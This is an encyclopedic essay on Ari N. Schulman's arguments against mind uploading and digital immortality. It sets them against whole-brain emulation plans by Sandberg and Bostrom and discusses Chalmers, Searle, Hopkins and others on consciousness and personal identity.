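# Ari N. Schulman's arguments against mind uploading and digital immortality

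## Mind uploading and Schulman's part in the debate

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer or copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer or other device. Nobody has yet done it. Science fiction writers have long used the idea, and since the 1980s it has also had serious advocates among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Many of them hope for digital immortality, in which a person would escape death by continuing to exist as an uploaded mind that could be backed up in case of accident and could move freely from one machine to another.

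Ari N. Schulman, editor of The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, has criticized this hope in print since 2009. He mainly argues that advocates of uploading misunderstand both computers and minds. Engineers build computers in separable layers, so a program can be moved from one machine to another, but brains, which nobody designed, may not have layers that can be separated in this way. This argument does not prove that uploading is impossible, and Schulman does not claim that it does. Schulman (2009), in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, allows that duplicating a mind at a very low level "may indeed prove possible."

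### What uploading would involve

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes three possible forms of uploading. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, analyze it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a computer model. The original brain does not survive. In gradual uploading, tiny robots inside a living brain each attach to one neuron, learn to imitate it and then replace it, until no neurons remain. Nondestructive uploading would leave the brain intact, but it would probably need a scanner fine enough to record the activity of living neurons and synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another). Chalmers did not expect such a scanner soon.

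A workshop in Oxford in May 2007 led to a detailed technical plan, mostly for the destructive form of uploading. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) call it a roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation*. A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The word "emulation" comes from computer science. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish it from "simulation," which reproduces the outward results of a system, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes that leads to them.

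Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference between simulation and emulation mathematically. A system has a state x(t), which changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I stands for the inputs, and an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F and f are the same rule, apart from a one-to-one relabeling of the states. Read strictly, these definitions would probably rule out a brain model even as a simulation, because as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system a tiny initial difference grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might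 have done.

To build an emulation, researchers would first scan a brain. They would separate it from the surrounding tissue, fix it chemically, perhaps dye it, and cut it into pieces small enough to image, making sure they could still match up the cells on either side of each cut. The workshop's participants thought the scan would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter), because the thinnest nerve fibers are only about 50 nanometers across.

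The researchers would then turn the scan into a model. Software would correct distortions and noise, fill in lost data, trace each cell, find the synapses, sort the cells into types and estimate how strongly each connection acts. The results would go into a database of the brain's parts. Finally, the researchers would run the model, which requires equations for the behavior of neurons and synapses, a very large computer, a simulated body and possibly a simulated world for the body to live in. The equations must also cover learning. The neuroscientist David Eagleman wrote in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) that unless experience changes the structure of the simulated brain, its owner could form no new memories, and he wondered whether immortality would then have any point.

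Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain, from broad modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants chose levels four to six as detailed enough. These range from networks of neurons that fire in pulses to the concentrations of chemicals inside compartments of each cell. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might have to include the states and positions of protein complexes. Sandberg and Bostrom present these results only as the opinion of a small group already interested in the project.

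The plan also rests on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which holds that there is a level of detail between the atom and the whole brain below which the finer workings don't matter to what happens above. They write that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. On their view, researchers would need to know the parts of the brain and the local rules by which those parts affect one another, but would not first need to understand how the parts produce intelligence or consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom consider this a practical advantage, while Schulman considers it a retreat from the original aim of artificial intelligence.

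### The case for uploading

The case for mind uploading usually starts from death. Randal Koene, a participant in the Oxford workshop, spoke at the Singularity Summit, a transhumanist gathering in New York in October 2009. According to Schulman's report in The New Atlantis, Koene argued that medicine against aging would not go far enough, because it would still leave people open to accidents and would do nothing about the limits of their intellects. He said the only solution was to end the mind's dependence on a single "substrate," the physical material that supports it. If the information in a mind were copied and kept in several places, the loss of any one body would no longer be final. Kenneth Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, more bluntly called brain preservation followed by uploading "a cure for death."

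Uploading can save a person from death only if the copy is that same person, so its advocates need an account of what a person is. The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed one, which he called pattern identity. Mark Gubrud, a critic of uploading who writes on technology and war, quotes Moravec's definition of a person's essence as "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body," rather than the machinery that supports the process. Moravec writes, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly."

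In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described an operation meant to make mind uploading believable. A robot surgeon studies a few neurons at a time until a computer can predict exactly when they will fire, then lets the computer's signals override theirs. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the patient should notice nothing. The surgeon repeats the procedure until the skull is empty. Moravec holds that the mind is then in the machine and that the patient has never lost consciousness.

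Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known popularizer of these ideas, makes much the same claim. Kurzweil writes that people should identify themselves with "the pattern of matter and energy that we represent" rather than with a particular set of particles. Biology gives this some support, since the brain constantly changes and replaces its own material. According to Schulman's account in The New Atlantis (2009), Kurzweil told the 2009 summit that swapping in mechanical parts would therefore matter little. If people survive the slow turnover of their atoms, the atoms cannot be what makes them who they are. This does not show that the pattern alone is enough, since in ordinary life the pattern and a single continuous body always go together.

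Functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever its material, underlies both statements. Pain, on this view, is roughly the state that injury tends to cause and that makes a creature wince, complain and avoid the source. Neurons can play that part, and in principle so could silicon. Computationalism is the narrower claim that the mind is a computation the brain carries out, and a functionalist need not accept it. If some of what neurons do turned out not to be computable, no program could take over their role. Chalmers, who is broadly a functionalist about consciousness, says that the possibility of a working computer duplicate is a substantive assumption.

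A critic in The New York Review of Books summed up the strongest version of computationalism as the view that minds are programs, that anything running the right program has mental states as literally as people do, and that the brain's biology is irrelevant. Whole-brain emulation fits awkwardly with the last claim. Its advocates think a mind could run on other hardware, but nobody has the program, so they propose to obtain it by copying the biology in enormous detail.

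Some advocates go further and treat belief in uploading as a test of whether someone accepts science. In *Workshop on Advancing Substrate Independent Minds Held in Teleplace* (2010), an attendee writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies concluded that uploading is feasible in principle and that no other position is compatible with materialism. But a materialist can consistently believe that consciousness depends on living tissue, as digestion does, and that a model of the tissue would not be conscious. Sandberg was more careful. In the later *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, he describes emulation as far beyond present abilities and "possibly not even feasible in theory."

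### Mind, identity and a life worth having

People who argue about uploading often treat three separate questions as one: whether the emulation would have a mind, whether it would be the same person as the original, and whether such a life would be worth having.

Chalmers contrasts functionalist and biological views on whether an upload would have a mind. Biological theorists hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious. If they are right, an upload might talk and behave exactly like the original, but no one would be there to experience the immortality. Chalmers leans toward the functionalists. He argues that no one can explain how either silicon or neurons could be conscious, and he knows of no difference in principle between them that would rule out consciousness in silicon.

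Even if an upload were conscious, there would still be the problem of personal identity, or what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. Chalmers asks the reader to imagine a twin who is an exact molecular duplicate. The twin has the same organization and the same kind of experiences, but if someone kills you and spares the twin, you die. Having the same organization is therefore not enough to make someone the same person. A functionalist about the mind can accept this and reject pattern identity, at least in its simplest form. Chalmers is inclined to think that a person could survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough to hesitate before trying it. Gubrud and other critics go further and accuse advocates of uploading of bringing back the soul under another name.

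Koene says life as an upload would be worth having because it would end frailty and greatly reduce suffering. Schulman doubts that people who look forward to such a life clearly understand what they would give up, beginning with meals and conversation. One could share this doubt and still accept that an upload would be conscious and would be the same person.

Sandberg and Bostrom also separate questions of mind and identity from the engineering. Their scale of success runs from a list of the brain's parts, through an emulation that shows the activity typical of a human brain, to one whose activity is recognizably like a particular individual's. The top two levels are an emulation with experiences of its own and one that is a true continuation of the original person. They don't examine these two because they consider both poorly understood and hard to test. Many of the uses they propose for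 emulation, such as trying out treatments or studying how brains work, might be possible without reaching these levels. Digital immortality would require both, and Sandberg and Bostrom mention it only on the condition that "concerns about individual identity" can be met.

### Schulman's career and writings

Schulman came to these questions from computing. The School of Civic Leadership at the University of Texas at Austin, where Schulman is journalist-in-residence, lists degrees in computer science and English from the same university. Schulman also worked as an "ontological engineer" on Cyc, an Austin project whose staff enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, as explicit statements in a logical language. One such statement is that all human beings have a height and a place of birth. The company behind Cyc puts the labor at 2,000 person-years, according to Schulman's essay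 *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal* (2023). Cyc belongs to the oldest school of artificial intelligence, whose members tried to set out the rules of reasoning directly. Schulman's 2009 essay is in large part about why the field moved away from that approach.

In 2009 Schulman was an assistant editor at The New Atlantis. Posts as senior editor and executive editor followed, and in September 2017 the journal announced Schulman's appointment as editor in *A Note to Our Readers* (2017). It also described Schulman as a frequent contributor to Futurisms, its blog on transhumanism, where most of the remarks on uploading appeared. The relevant texts are few:

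- Winter 2009: *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, a 23-page essay on artificial intelligence that turns to copying the brain in its second half.
- October 2009: blog posts from the Singularity Summit, including the reports on Koene and Kurzweil and a few lines on a talk by Sandberg about the roadmap.
- December 2009: *An Ideal Model for WBE (or, I Can Haz Whole-Brain Emulation)*, a post on an IBM simulation that news reports had compared to a cat's brain.
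- June 2010: posts from the H+ Summit, a transhumanist conference at Harvard, among them reports on two talks about preserving brains for later uploading and on a talk by the philosopher Patrick Hopkins against uploading, as well as closing reflections on the event.
- Summer 2023: *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal*, whose subject is language models, but which bears on what Schulman had written about machines and minds in 2009.

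Only the two essays are extended arguments. Most of the rest are short, sometimes casual reports that Schulman wrote during the conferences, in some cases while the speaker was still talking. Schulman calls Sandberg's talk "mostly like a hodgepodge" and in the same sentence admits to being distracted by setting up to blog. In another post from the H+ Summit, which the blog Amor Mundi (2010) quoted with pleasure, Schulman jokes that Steve Jobs, whose Apple computers kept failing on the first day, was at least only asking people to buy his machines, "not that we literally live in them." The posts are better evidence of how Schulman reacted to the advocates in person than of a worked-out position.

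Schulman does not seem to have written about uploading at length since. His author page at The New Atlantis lists selected Futurisms posts up to March 2014, and the last one with brain emulation in its title is from December 2009.

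## The 2009 essay: would copying a brain reproduce the mind?

*Why Minds Are Not Like Computers* opens with a complaint about vocabulary. Advocates of artificial intelligence describe the mind as software, the brain as hardware and neurons as processing units, and Schulman thinks they do so casually, without checking how computers actually work. Schulman does not number the steps of the argument that follows, but it runs roughly like this:

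1. Engineers build a computer in layers, and anyone can explain what happens in one layer in that layer's own terms.
2. A program can therefore run on very different machines, and people can copy it without copying the hardware.
3. AI researchers assumed that minds have the same kind of layers, so that the mind is a program and the brain happens to run it.
4. They first tried to write down the rules of reasoning, then turned to general learning techniques, and some finally proposed to copy neurons. This retreat suggests that the mind has no program at the level of thought.
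5. Copying neurons would be enough only if they formed a layer that separates cleanly from everything beneath it. Nobody designed the brain that way, and mind and brain change each other.
6. A copy would therefore have to include every level that affects the mind and that the mind affects.
7. Such a copy may be possible, but its makers would have given up the idea that minds are like computers.

Few people would dispute what Schulman says about computers. The harder question is how much of it carries over to brains.

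### Sorting a bookshelf

Schulman explains layers with the example of a boss who asks an employee to alphabetize a shelf of books. The employee might find the alphabetically first title, swap it into first place, and repeat with the remaining books. Or the employee might pick a book at random, move the earlier titles to its left and the later ones to its right, and then do the same within each group. The boss will notice at most that the second method is faster. To the boss, the sorting is a black box, which one can describe completely by saying which outputs it gives for which inputs, whatever happens inside.

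A computer can do this job even though its basic operations involve only numbers. A programmer gives each letter a number, writes each title as a list of numbers, and breaks the procedure down until every instruction is about as simple as comparing two numbers. Real computers have many layers of such translation. The user interface depends on a programming language, which depends on machine language, the design of the processor, logic gates and finally transistors. Schulman calls each layer "causally closed," meaning that one can understand its behavior without referring to the layers above or below. This is why people can use a web browser without knowing what the processor is doing.

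The translation is hard to reverse. Suppose a friend hands over a long list of instructions, each no harder than deciding whether two numbers are equal. Anyone who follows the list will finish the job, but may never work out that it sorts anything, let alone that it sorts books rather than addresses. The philosopher Roland Puccetti invented a similar case in a commentary on John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). A man who has never heard of chess sits at a console that shows him combinations of letters and numbers, with scores for where each might lead. By rejecting the low scores, he plays decent chess without knowing it is a game. Puccetti concluded that chess programs don't understand chess. The case also supports Schulman's narrower point that someone can know every low-level step and still miss what the steps are for.

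In the Turing Test, a computer tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Schulman criticizes a common reading of the test using the idea of a black box, a system observed only through its inputs and outputs. He says Turing proposed the test because nobody can observe another being's thoughts directly, and that later researchers mistook a test of behavior for a definition of thinking. He argues that behavior rarely reveals how a program works unless its designer supplies a specification, and that even a complete account of inputs and outputs would leave out first-person experience.

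*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives an example of how a system can imitate a person without reproducing their memories. A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to rebuild a person from written records. Whole-brain emulation is a different proposal, because its advocates want to copy the brain's internal workings.

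### The retreat from reasoning to neurons

Schulman describes the history of AI as a descent through the layers of the mind. In 1955 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote Logic Theorist, a program that modeled human problem-solving and proved many of the theorems in Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Its success encouraged researchers to look for the rules of reason, and for two decades they did well on simple problems. By the late 1970s they had begun to see that the same approach would not work for recognizing objects, steering a robot around obstacles or understanding children's stories.

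Researchers then turned to general techniques that learn from data. To recognize faces, for instance, a program measures many properties of pictures labeled as containing faces, then finds which properties predict a face in a new picture. This works, but the properties have little to do with how anyone would describe a face. Finally, some advocates of strong AI (the thesis that a programmed computer could be intelligent, conscious and emotional) proposed copying the brain neuron by neuron to produce a mind without understanding intelligence at all.

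Schulman treats the claim that the mind is a program as an empirical hypothesis, and argues that the longer researchers fail to write the program, the more confident we should be that it doesn't exist. This is a reasonable kind of inference, but Schulman simplifies the history. Work on neurons was part of artificial intelligence from the start, not a last resort. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), the field's founding document by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, already lists "neuron nets" among its topics. Marvin Minsky had written a doctoral thesis on them, and Nathaniel Rochester had worked on simulating them. These were hypothetical neurons, though, and nobody at Dartmouth planned to copy a particular brain.

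Schulman also quotes the proposal as asserting that a machine can simulate every feature of intelligence. He leaves out that McCarthy and colleagues called this a "conjecture" and said it held "in principle." Fifty years of failure is weaker evidence against a conjecture about what is possible in principle than against a promise to do it.

Conscious Entities, a blog about consciousness, raised similar doubts in a 2009 response to the essay. The blogger thought that even the early optimists had started with single modules and simplified tasks, and that projects to simulate neurons showed growing confidence in the power of computers more than a loss of confidence in AI. The blogger also pointed out that recovering a program from its machine code is very hard, so years of looking at neurons without finding a theory of consciousness don't show that there is none to find. Schulman's objection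 to functionalism seemed to the blogger to be only "that it hasn't worked yet."

The bookshelf example supports the blogger. If a person can follow every step of a sorting program without discovering that it sorts, then neuroscientists could study neurons for a century without seeing the mind's program, even if there is one. The failure of the early AI researchers is better evidence for Schulman, because they tried to write the program from the top down. But they failed with rules that people can write out by hand, and a mind might run on a program too large or too strange to write that way.

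### The Chinese Room

Schulman thinks people who argue about AI often talk past each other because they are describing different layers. Critics such as Joseph Weizenbaum write about love and silence and conclude that the mind can't be mechanical, while supporters such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks write about biomolecules and conclude that it must be. Both sides could be right about the layer they describe.

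Schulman's main example is Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows only English sits in a room with batches of Chinese symbols and instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the instructions, matching characters by their shapes, and passes back answers good enough to convince them that he understands Chinese, though he doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the argument's broader target is functionalism.

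Schulman finds three claims in Searle's argument that people seldom separate. The first and most modest is that a machine doesn't understand something merely because it follows the same formal rules as a person. A graphing calculator solves equations, and few people think it understands math. The second is that a program could seem to understand without understanding. Schulman accepts both. The third is Searle's conclusion that no program could ever be enough for a mind. Schulman rejects this as a plain error of logic, because a fact about one program proves nothing about all of them. Searle originally had in mind a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about simple stories. In later versions of the thought experiment, the room can carry on any conversation, which would take a vastly more complex program.

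The most common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that this assumes what it should prove. Ray Kurzweil made the same complaint about Searle, who treats it as obvious that the room isn't conscious. Schulman thinks both complaints are right, and that nobody can tell from the story whether the room understands. He therefore agrees with Searle much less than the essay's title suggests.

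### Pattern and particles

Schulman's case against emulation begins with the difference between designed machines and natural things. Engineers deliberately build computers in layers. Scientists also divide nature into physics, chemistry, biology and psychology, but they do so to make explanation easier, and a complete account of a chemical reaction still needs some physics. Schulman doubts that the brain has any layer that one could separate completely from the others.

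Schulman cites evidence that influence runs both ways between mind and brain. A mind persists while the brain replaces its particles, so the higher level has some independence. But chemical imbalances and changes in the brain's structure alter the mind, so the lower level has some independence too. Schulman calls this a "tangled hierarchy" and concludes that the pattern can't be separated from the particles in the way Kurzweil's claim that a person is a pattern requires.

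Influence in both directions does not by itself prevent simulation. In a weather model, winds move heat and differences in heat drive the winds, and the program calculates both. Sandberg and Bostrom give an example from the brain. Suppose that groups of neurons bind separate features into a single concept by firing in rhythm. If the rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of those will produce it, even if the modelers don't add it by hand or know that it matters.

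Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation, meaning that there is a level below which finer detail stops mattering. Modelers would have to simulate the brain down to that level, but no further. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* compares this to a Nintendo emulator, which has to reproduce the console's operations on bits but can ignore its circuits and the quality of its silicon. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, whose overall behavior physicists can predict without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, because predicting the large swirls requires simulating the small ones. In the brain, a modeler might be able to replace the chemistry of a synapse with a simple rule for its effect on signals, or individual molecules with their concentrations, but no one knew in 2008 whether either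 would work.

One of Schulman's examples suggests that such a level can exist in nature without a designer. He asks whether we can consider the heat of a stone dropped into a cold pond without examining its molecules. For most purposes we can, since a few measured properties of the stone are enough to predict how it cools. The layers of a computer are not perfectly separate either. A failing memory chip can crash a word processor, and examining the word processor won't reveal why. Separability comes in degrees, and emulation depends on whether some level of the brain is separable enough.

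Some philosophers and neuroscientists now defend a stronger version of Schulman's doubt. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Anil Seth believes that the need to keep a body alive extends to every level of biology, so the mind can't be separated from the brain the way software can be from hardware. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Cao argues that what a part does limits what it can be made of. Hilary Putnam once thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that creatures with very different physical makeup share some psychological states, but Cao considers this much less likely now that neuroscientists know how many kinds of activity matter in a brain.

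Researchers have not settled which level is right. Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), particular proteins and glial cells among the details that a faithful emulation may need, and they say only experiments can show which ones it needs. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat much of the current dispute over conscious AI as a disagreement about which level of description matters, from outward behavior down to physical causes and out to the whole organism in its environment. Schulman had already urged both sides in 2009 to say which level they meant.

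### Replacing neurons with chips

The neuron is the usual candidate for the functional unit, the smallest part of the brain whose input-output behavior one would have to copy to reproduce the mind. In another commentary on *Minds, brains, and programs*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing more and more of a person's brain cells with chips, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaces. If Searle were right that understanding depends on the brain's material, Pylyshyn wrote, you would probably go on speaking just as before, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it." Pylyshyn meant this as an absurd consequence of Searle's view.

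Schulman agrees that if neurons were black boxes, this would be absurd. But if a neuron does things that its electrical inputs and outputs don't capture, the operation Pylyshyn describes would slowly kill the patient, one brain cell at a time.

In Pylyshyn's story, the patient goes on talking normally because the chips do everything for the rest of the brain that the cells did. If the chips left out something important, such as a chemical signal to neighboring cells, the patient would sooner or later start to slur, forget or fall silent, and the surgeons would notice. They could then try to build a chip that also released the chemical. Schulman's objection is strong against the assumption that electrical signals are enough, but it doesn't show that no chip could do everything the cells did.

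Chalmers uses the same kind of operation to argue that consciousness would survive it. As the replacements go on, consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay. If it vanished suddenly, a single replacement would have to cause the whole loss. Surgeons could divide that replacement into ten smaller ones and repeat the test, until either the loss turned out to be gradual or replacing one tiny component eliminated consciousness entirely. Chalmers finds the latter extremely unlikely.

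If consciousness faded instead, at some stage the patient would no longer experience color or sound, for example, but would still behave as before, say that nothing had changed and apparently believe it. Chalmers doubts that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience. That leaves the third possibility, that consciousness stays.

Searle imagined the fading case and drew the opposite conclusion from Chalmers. *The symbol grounding problem in strong AI*, a post on the transhumanist mailing list ExI, quotes a passage from Searle in which doctors hold up a red object before a patient with chips in the visual cortex. The patient wants to cry out that everything has gone dark, but hears their own voice say calmly, "I see a red object in front of me." No outside examination could settle the disagreement, since both Searle and Chalmers assume that the patient's behavior stays the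 same. Chalmers's argument depends on how hard it is to believe that such a patient could exist, so a reader who finds Searle's description believable has no strong reason to accept Chalmers's argument.

Chalmers asks what would follow if each replacement duplicated the original part perfectly, including any parts smaller than a neuron that turn out to matter. Schulman's doubt comes earlier in the argument, because he questions whether anyone could make such replacements.

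### How exact a copy would have to be

No designer can supply the neuron's specification, so researchers would have to work it out by observation, and Schulman points out that they could never be certain they had it right. He asks whether a duplicate of a computer processor would be good enough if it got 95 percent of its operations right, or 99.9 percent, when a program contains billions of instructions.

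For a processor the answer is clearly no. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and every step has to succeed, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99.9 percent accuracy, a run of 10,000 steps succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.5 in 100,000. For 99 percent of such runs to succeed, the processor could make only about one error per million steps.

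Brains may not work like this, because when many neurons carry the same signal, the brain can rely on their average, in which independent errors partly cancel. Averaging *n* such neurons reduces the noise by a factor of the square root of *n*, so averaging 10,000 cuts it a hundredfold. A copy could then behave quite accurately as a whole even if each of its units were fairly inaccurate.

Averaging doesn't help with an error that all the units share. If a model leaves out a chemical that makes every neuron slightly more excitable, all 10,000 will be wrong in the same direction, and so will their average. Some signals may not be averages. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating single neurons could influence an animal's decisions about what it sensed. They would accept errors smaller than the brain's own noise, which is a sensible standard, but researchers would have to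 check it part by part. Schulman is right to ask for a number, but the processor example probably makes the required number look more demanding than it is.

Schulman also wonders whether the search for the right level might end in quantum physics, which is "decidedly nondeterministic and nonprocedural." Randomness alone would not prevent a simulation, because a program can draw random numbers with the right probabilities. It won't reproduce the particular outcomes that occur in someone's brain, but it can produce outcomes that might have occurred there. A process that no computer could even approximate, however, would be a real obstacle.

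The practical difficulties at this level are much worse. Sandberg and Bostrom think simulating every particle would plausibly be enough even if consciousness depends on quantum effects, but they warn that the computing may be fundamentally infeasible and that physics may limit how much a scan could record. Pylyshyn was more confident: "Let Searle name the level, and it can be simulated perfectly well." Kurzweil expected that simulating a lower level would take only another decade or two. Neither could know this without knowing which level had to be simulated.

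### What Schulman concedes

Schulman grants the advocates of uploading two points that many critics would not. The first is that if a program completely describes a thinking system at one level, running it must also produce the levels above, including thoughts, even if the program never mentions them. In the same way, carrying out every numerical comparison also sorts the books. Schulman makes this point in discussing Searle, who says both that people are "the instantiations of any number of computer programs" and that no program is enough for thought, which Schulman finds contradictory.

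Searle could answer that a brain's program and its thoughts belong to the same physical object, but another machine running the same program might not share the thoughts, just as it would not share the brain's weight or temperature. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) allows that someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips, but holds that its program alone would not make it think. Schulman's concession therefore depends on the mind being a level above the program, as sorting is, and he gives no argument for that in the essay.

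Schulman also concedes that copying the brain at a very low level may work, but he argues that it would fall far short of what AI researchers first wanted. People who had copied a mind without understanding it would not know how to control or improve it. They also could not pick out a single skill or memory and move it into someone else's head, as some transhumanists hope to do.

Sandberg and Bostrom think the builders of an emulation would need some understanding just to know which data to collect. Conscious Entities compared building an emulation to clockmaking. Cogs and springs are all we need to make a clock, even though they aren't what a clock essentially is, and perhaps someone could build a working clock before fully understanding its escapement, the part that regulates its ticking. In the same way, a program might sustain a mind even if the mind isn't simply a program.

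Schulman's complaint matters a good deal if the goal is to understand intelligence, but much less if the goal is to avoid death, because a copy could serve that purpose even if nobody could explain how it worked.

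## The 2009 and 2010 conferences: copies, identity and bodily life

In the 2009 essay, Schulman mainly asked whether a copy would have a mind at all. He took up personal identity later, in short blog posts he wrote from two transhumanist conferences, the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009 and the H+ Summit at Harvard in June 2010. By the end of the second conference, he was also asking why anyone would want to live as an upload.

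### Koene and Kurzweil in New York

Koene based his case for backing up minds on a distinction between biological death, when the body fails, and information-theoretic death, when the information that makes up the mind is lost beyond recovery. According to Schulman's report in The New Atlantis, Koene called the fight against biological death a "game of whack-a-mole," because the same decline keeps showing up as new diseases. Backup copies would prevent information-theoretic death even when the body failed.

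Koene also wanted neuroscientists to use emulations to test treatments for brain disorders and devices that would alter the brain, since such tests would be too risky on humans. Someone in the audience asked why an emulated person shouldn't have the same right as anyone else not to be experimented on. Koene saw no reason why they shouldn't, and the audience applauded. Schulman thought Koene hadn't noticed the tension between this answer and his proposal, because if there was no ethical difference between the emulation and the human, it was unclear why experimenting on the emulation would be better.

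A commenter on the post answered that researchers can undo any damage an experiment does to an emulation, and added that Koene had made this point at the talk. They would presumably save the emulation beforehand and restore the saved version afterward. Surgeons can't do this for their patients, so Koene can say that emulations and humans have equal rights but face unequal risks. But restoring a saved version wouldn't cancel pain that the emulation had already felt. Someone would also have to shut down the damaged version, and whether that counts as healing a person or killing one depends on whether the restored version is the same person. Requiring the emulation's consent, as doctors do with human volunteers, would make Koene's position consistent, but he could then no longer assume that emulations would be available for experiments too dangerous for anyone else.

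Kurzweil spoke last that day and responded to Chalmers, who had raised brain emulation. Kurzweil said that nobody thinks emulating a brain would complete AI, but that the engineering would let researchers understand intelligence. Schulman, in The New Atlantis (2009), doubted that copying something at a very low level would necessarily reveal its higher-level structure, and complained that Kurzweil and his followers had never explained how it would.

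An emulation would be easier to study than a living brain, because researchers could stop it, read the state of any neuron, change one connection and run it again. But in Schulman's bookshelf example, seeing every step was not enough to reveal the purpose, so Kurzweil needs to explain how researchers would infer the purpose from the steps.

### Hopkins's case against transfer

Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher at Millsaps College in Mississippi, is a transhumanist who told Gubrud that he "would love to be uploaded," but his ten-minute talk at the H+ Summit was called "Why Uploading Will Not Work." He began by saying that people describe the mind as being "in" a brain and talk of "moving" it to a computer, as if it were an object that could be transferred between containers. Hopkins said that naturalist theories of mind don't support this picture. He argued that even if the mind is a pattern,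 a pattern is a way of organizing matter and can't be removed and carried somewhere else.

Advocates could reply that they are only speaking loosely. But they do claim that the person survives, so Hopkins asked whether copying someone is enough for that. Schulman's report in The New Atlantis (2010) gives his example, which goes like this:

1. A gunman holds a gun to your head. He says he will copy your mind into the next room and then shoot you. You are frightened, but perhaps you expect to fall asleep here and wake up there.
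2. He makes the copy, then says he was joking and lowers the gun. You are still in the first room, so the person next door can't be you.
3. Your relationship to that person is the same as it was a moment earlier. Only the position of the gun has changed.
4. The person next door would therefore not have been you if the gunman had fired.

Chalmers makes the same argument about a man called Dave, whose upload, DigiDave, wakes up while the original BioDave is still alive. If Dave has not become DigiDave, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave would make him DigiDave. One way to resist the argument is to reject the third step. On a closest-continuer theory, people survive as whichever later being is most closely related to them. That is BioDave while he lives, and DigiDave if BioDave dies. The gun then matters, but whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to another body in another room.

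Another answer is that Dave survives only if exactly one later person continues his psychology. The philosopher Eric Olson, a critic of uploading, finds this worse. He points out in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that a painless scan would then be fatal whenever someone used it to make an upload, because two people would continue the original's psychology. Martians could be scanning you now, and if they made an upload, you would stop existing mid-sentence without anyone noticing.

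Schulman called Hopkins's talk "easily the best talk of the conference so far" and found it convincing. He took it to show that personal identity requires more than psychological continuity, the persistence of memories and other mental states. He also noticed that the title overstated the argument. Hopkins assumes that someone could build a conscious machine very like an existing person, which Schulman had questioned in 2009. The two arguments are therefore independent. Even if Schulman was wrong about the brain's layers and engineers made a perfect copy, Hopkins could still say that the original had died.

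### The charge of dualism

Hopkins thought that advocates of uploading took their language from religious talk of souls and spirits. Schulman thought computer science was a far more likely source. "Computers are heavily dualistic systems," he writes in The New Atlantis, and people who believe the brain is a computer treat it as dualistic too. This summarizes the 2009 argument about layers, since a program can leave one machine and run on another.

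The history partly supports both of them. According to Gubrud, people in the 1980s and 1990s called the idea "downloading" and mostly wanted backup copies in case of accident, which sounds like computing. "Uploading" only later became what he calls "a dream of ascension and transcendence."

Gubrud published his own attack, which doesn't represent Schulman's view, as a guest post on Futurisms a few days before the talk. He argues that advocates always need a name for whatever passes from the old brain to the new one, such as Moravec's "pattern" or Kurzweil's "fundamental identity," and that each name is a substitute for "soul." He also rejects Moravec's assurance that a patient who notices nothing has survived, because you also wouldn't notice a bomb destroying your brain faster than neurons can signal. Gubrud is more confident than Schulman about the engineering. He thinks uploading is possible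 in principle and probably in practice, but that it would almost certainly kill the person uploaded.

Max More, who led an early transhumanist group called the Extropians, answered in the comments under Gubrud's post, "The uploading idea is not dualist, it's functionalist." He thinks people could survive without their present bodies, but only if they had another physical embodiment, perhaps spread over several places. He made an exception for Moravec, who he said sometimes seemed to regard mathematical abstractions as the primary reality.

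More is right that uploading doesn't require an immaterial soul. But functionalism is a theory of what it takes to be in pain or to remember Paris, and it doesn't determine which person is in pain, as Chalmers's example of the molecular twin shows. Hopkins could therefore accept everything More says and keep his own conclusion.

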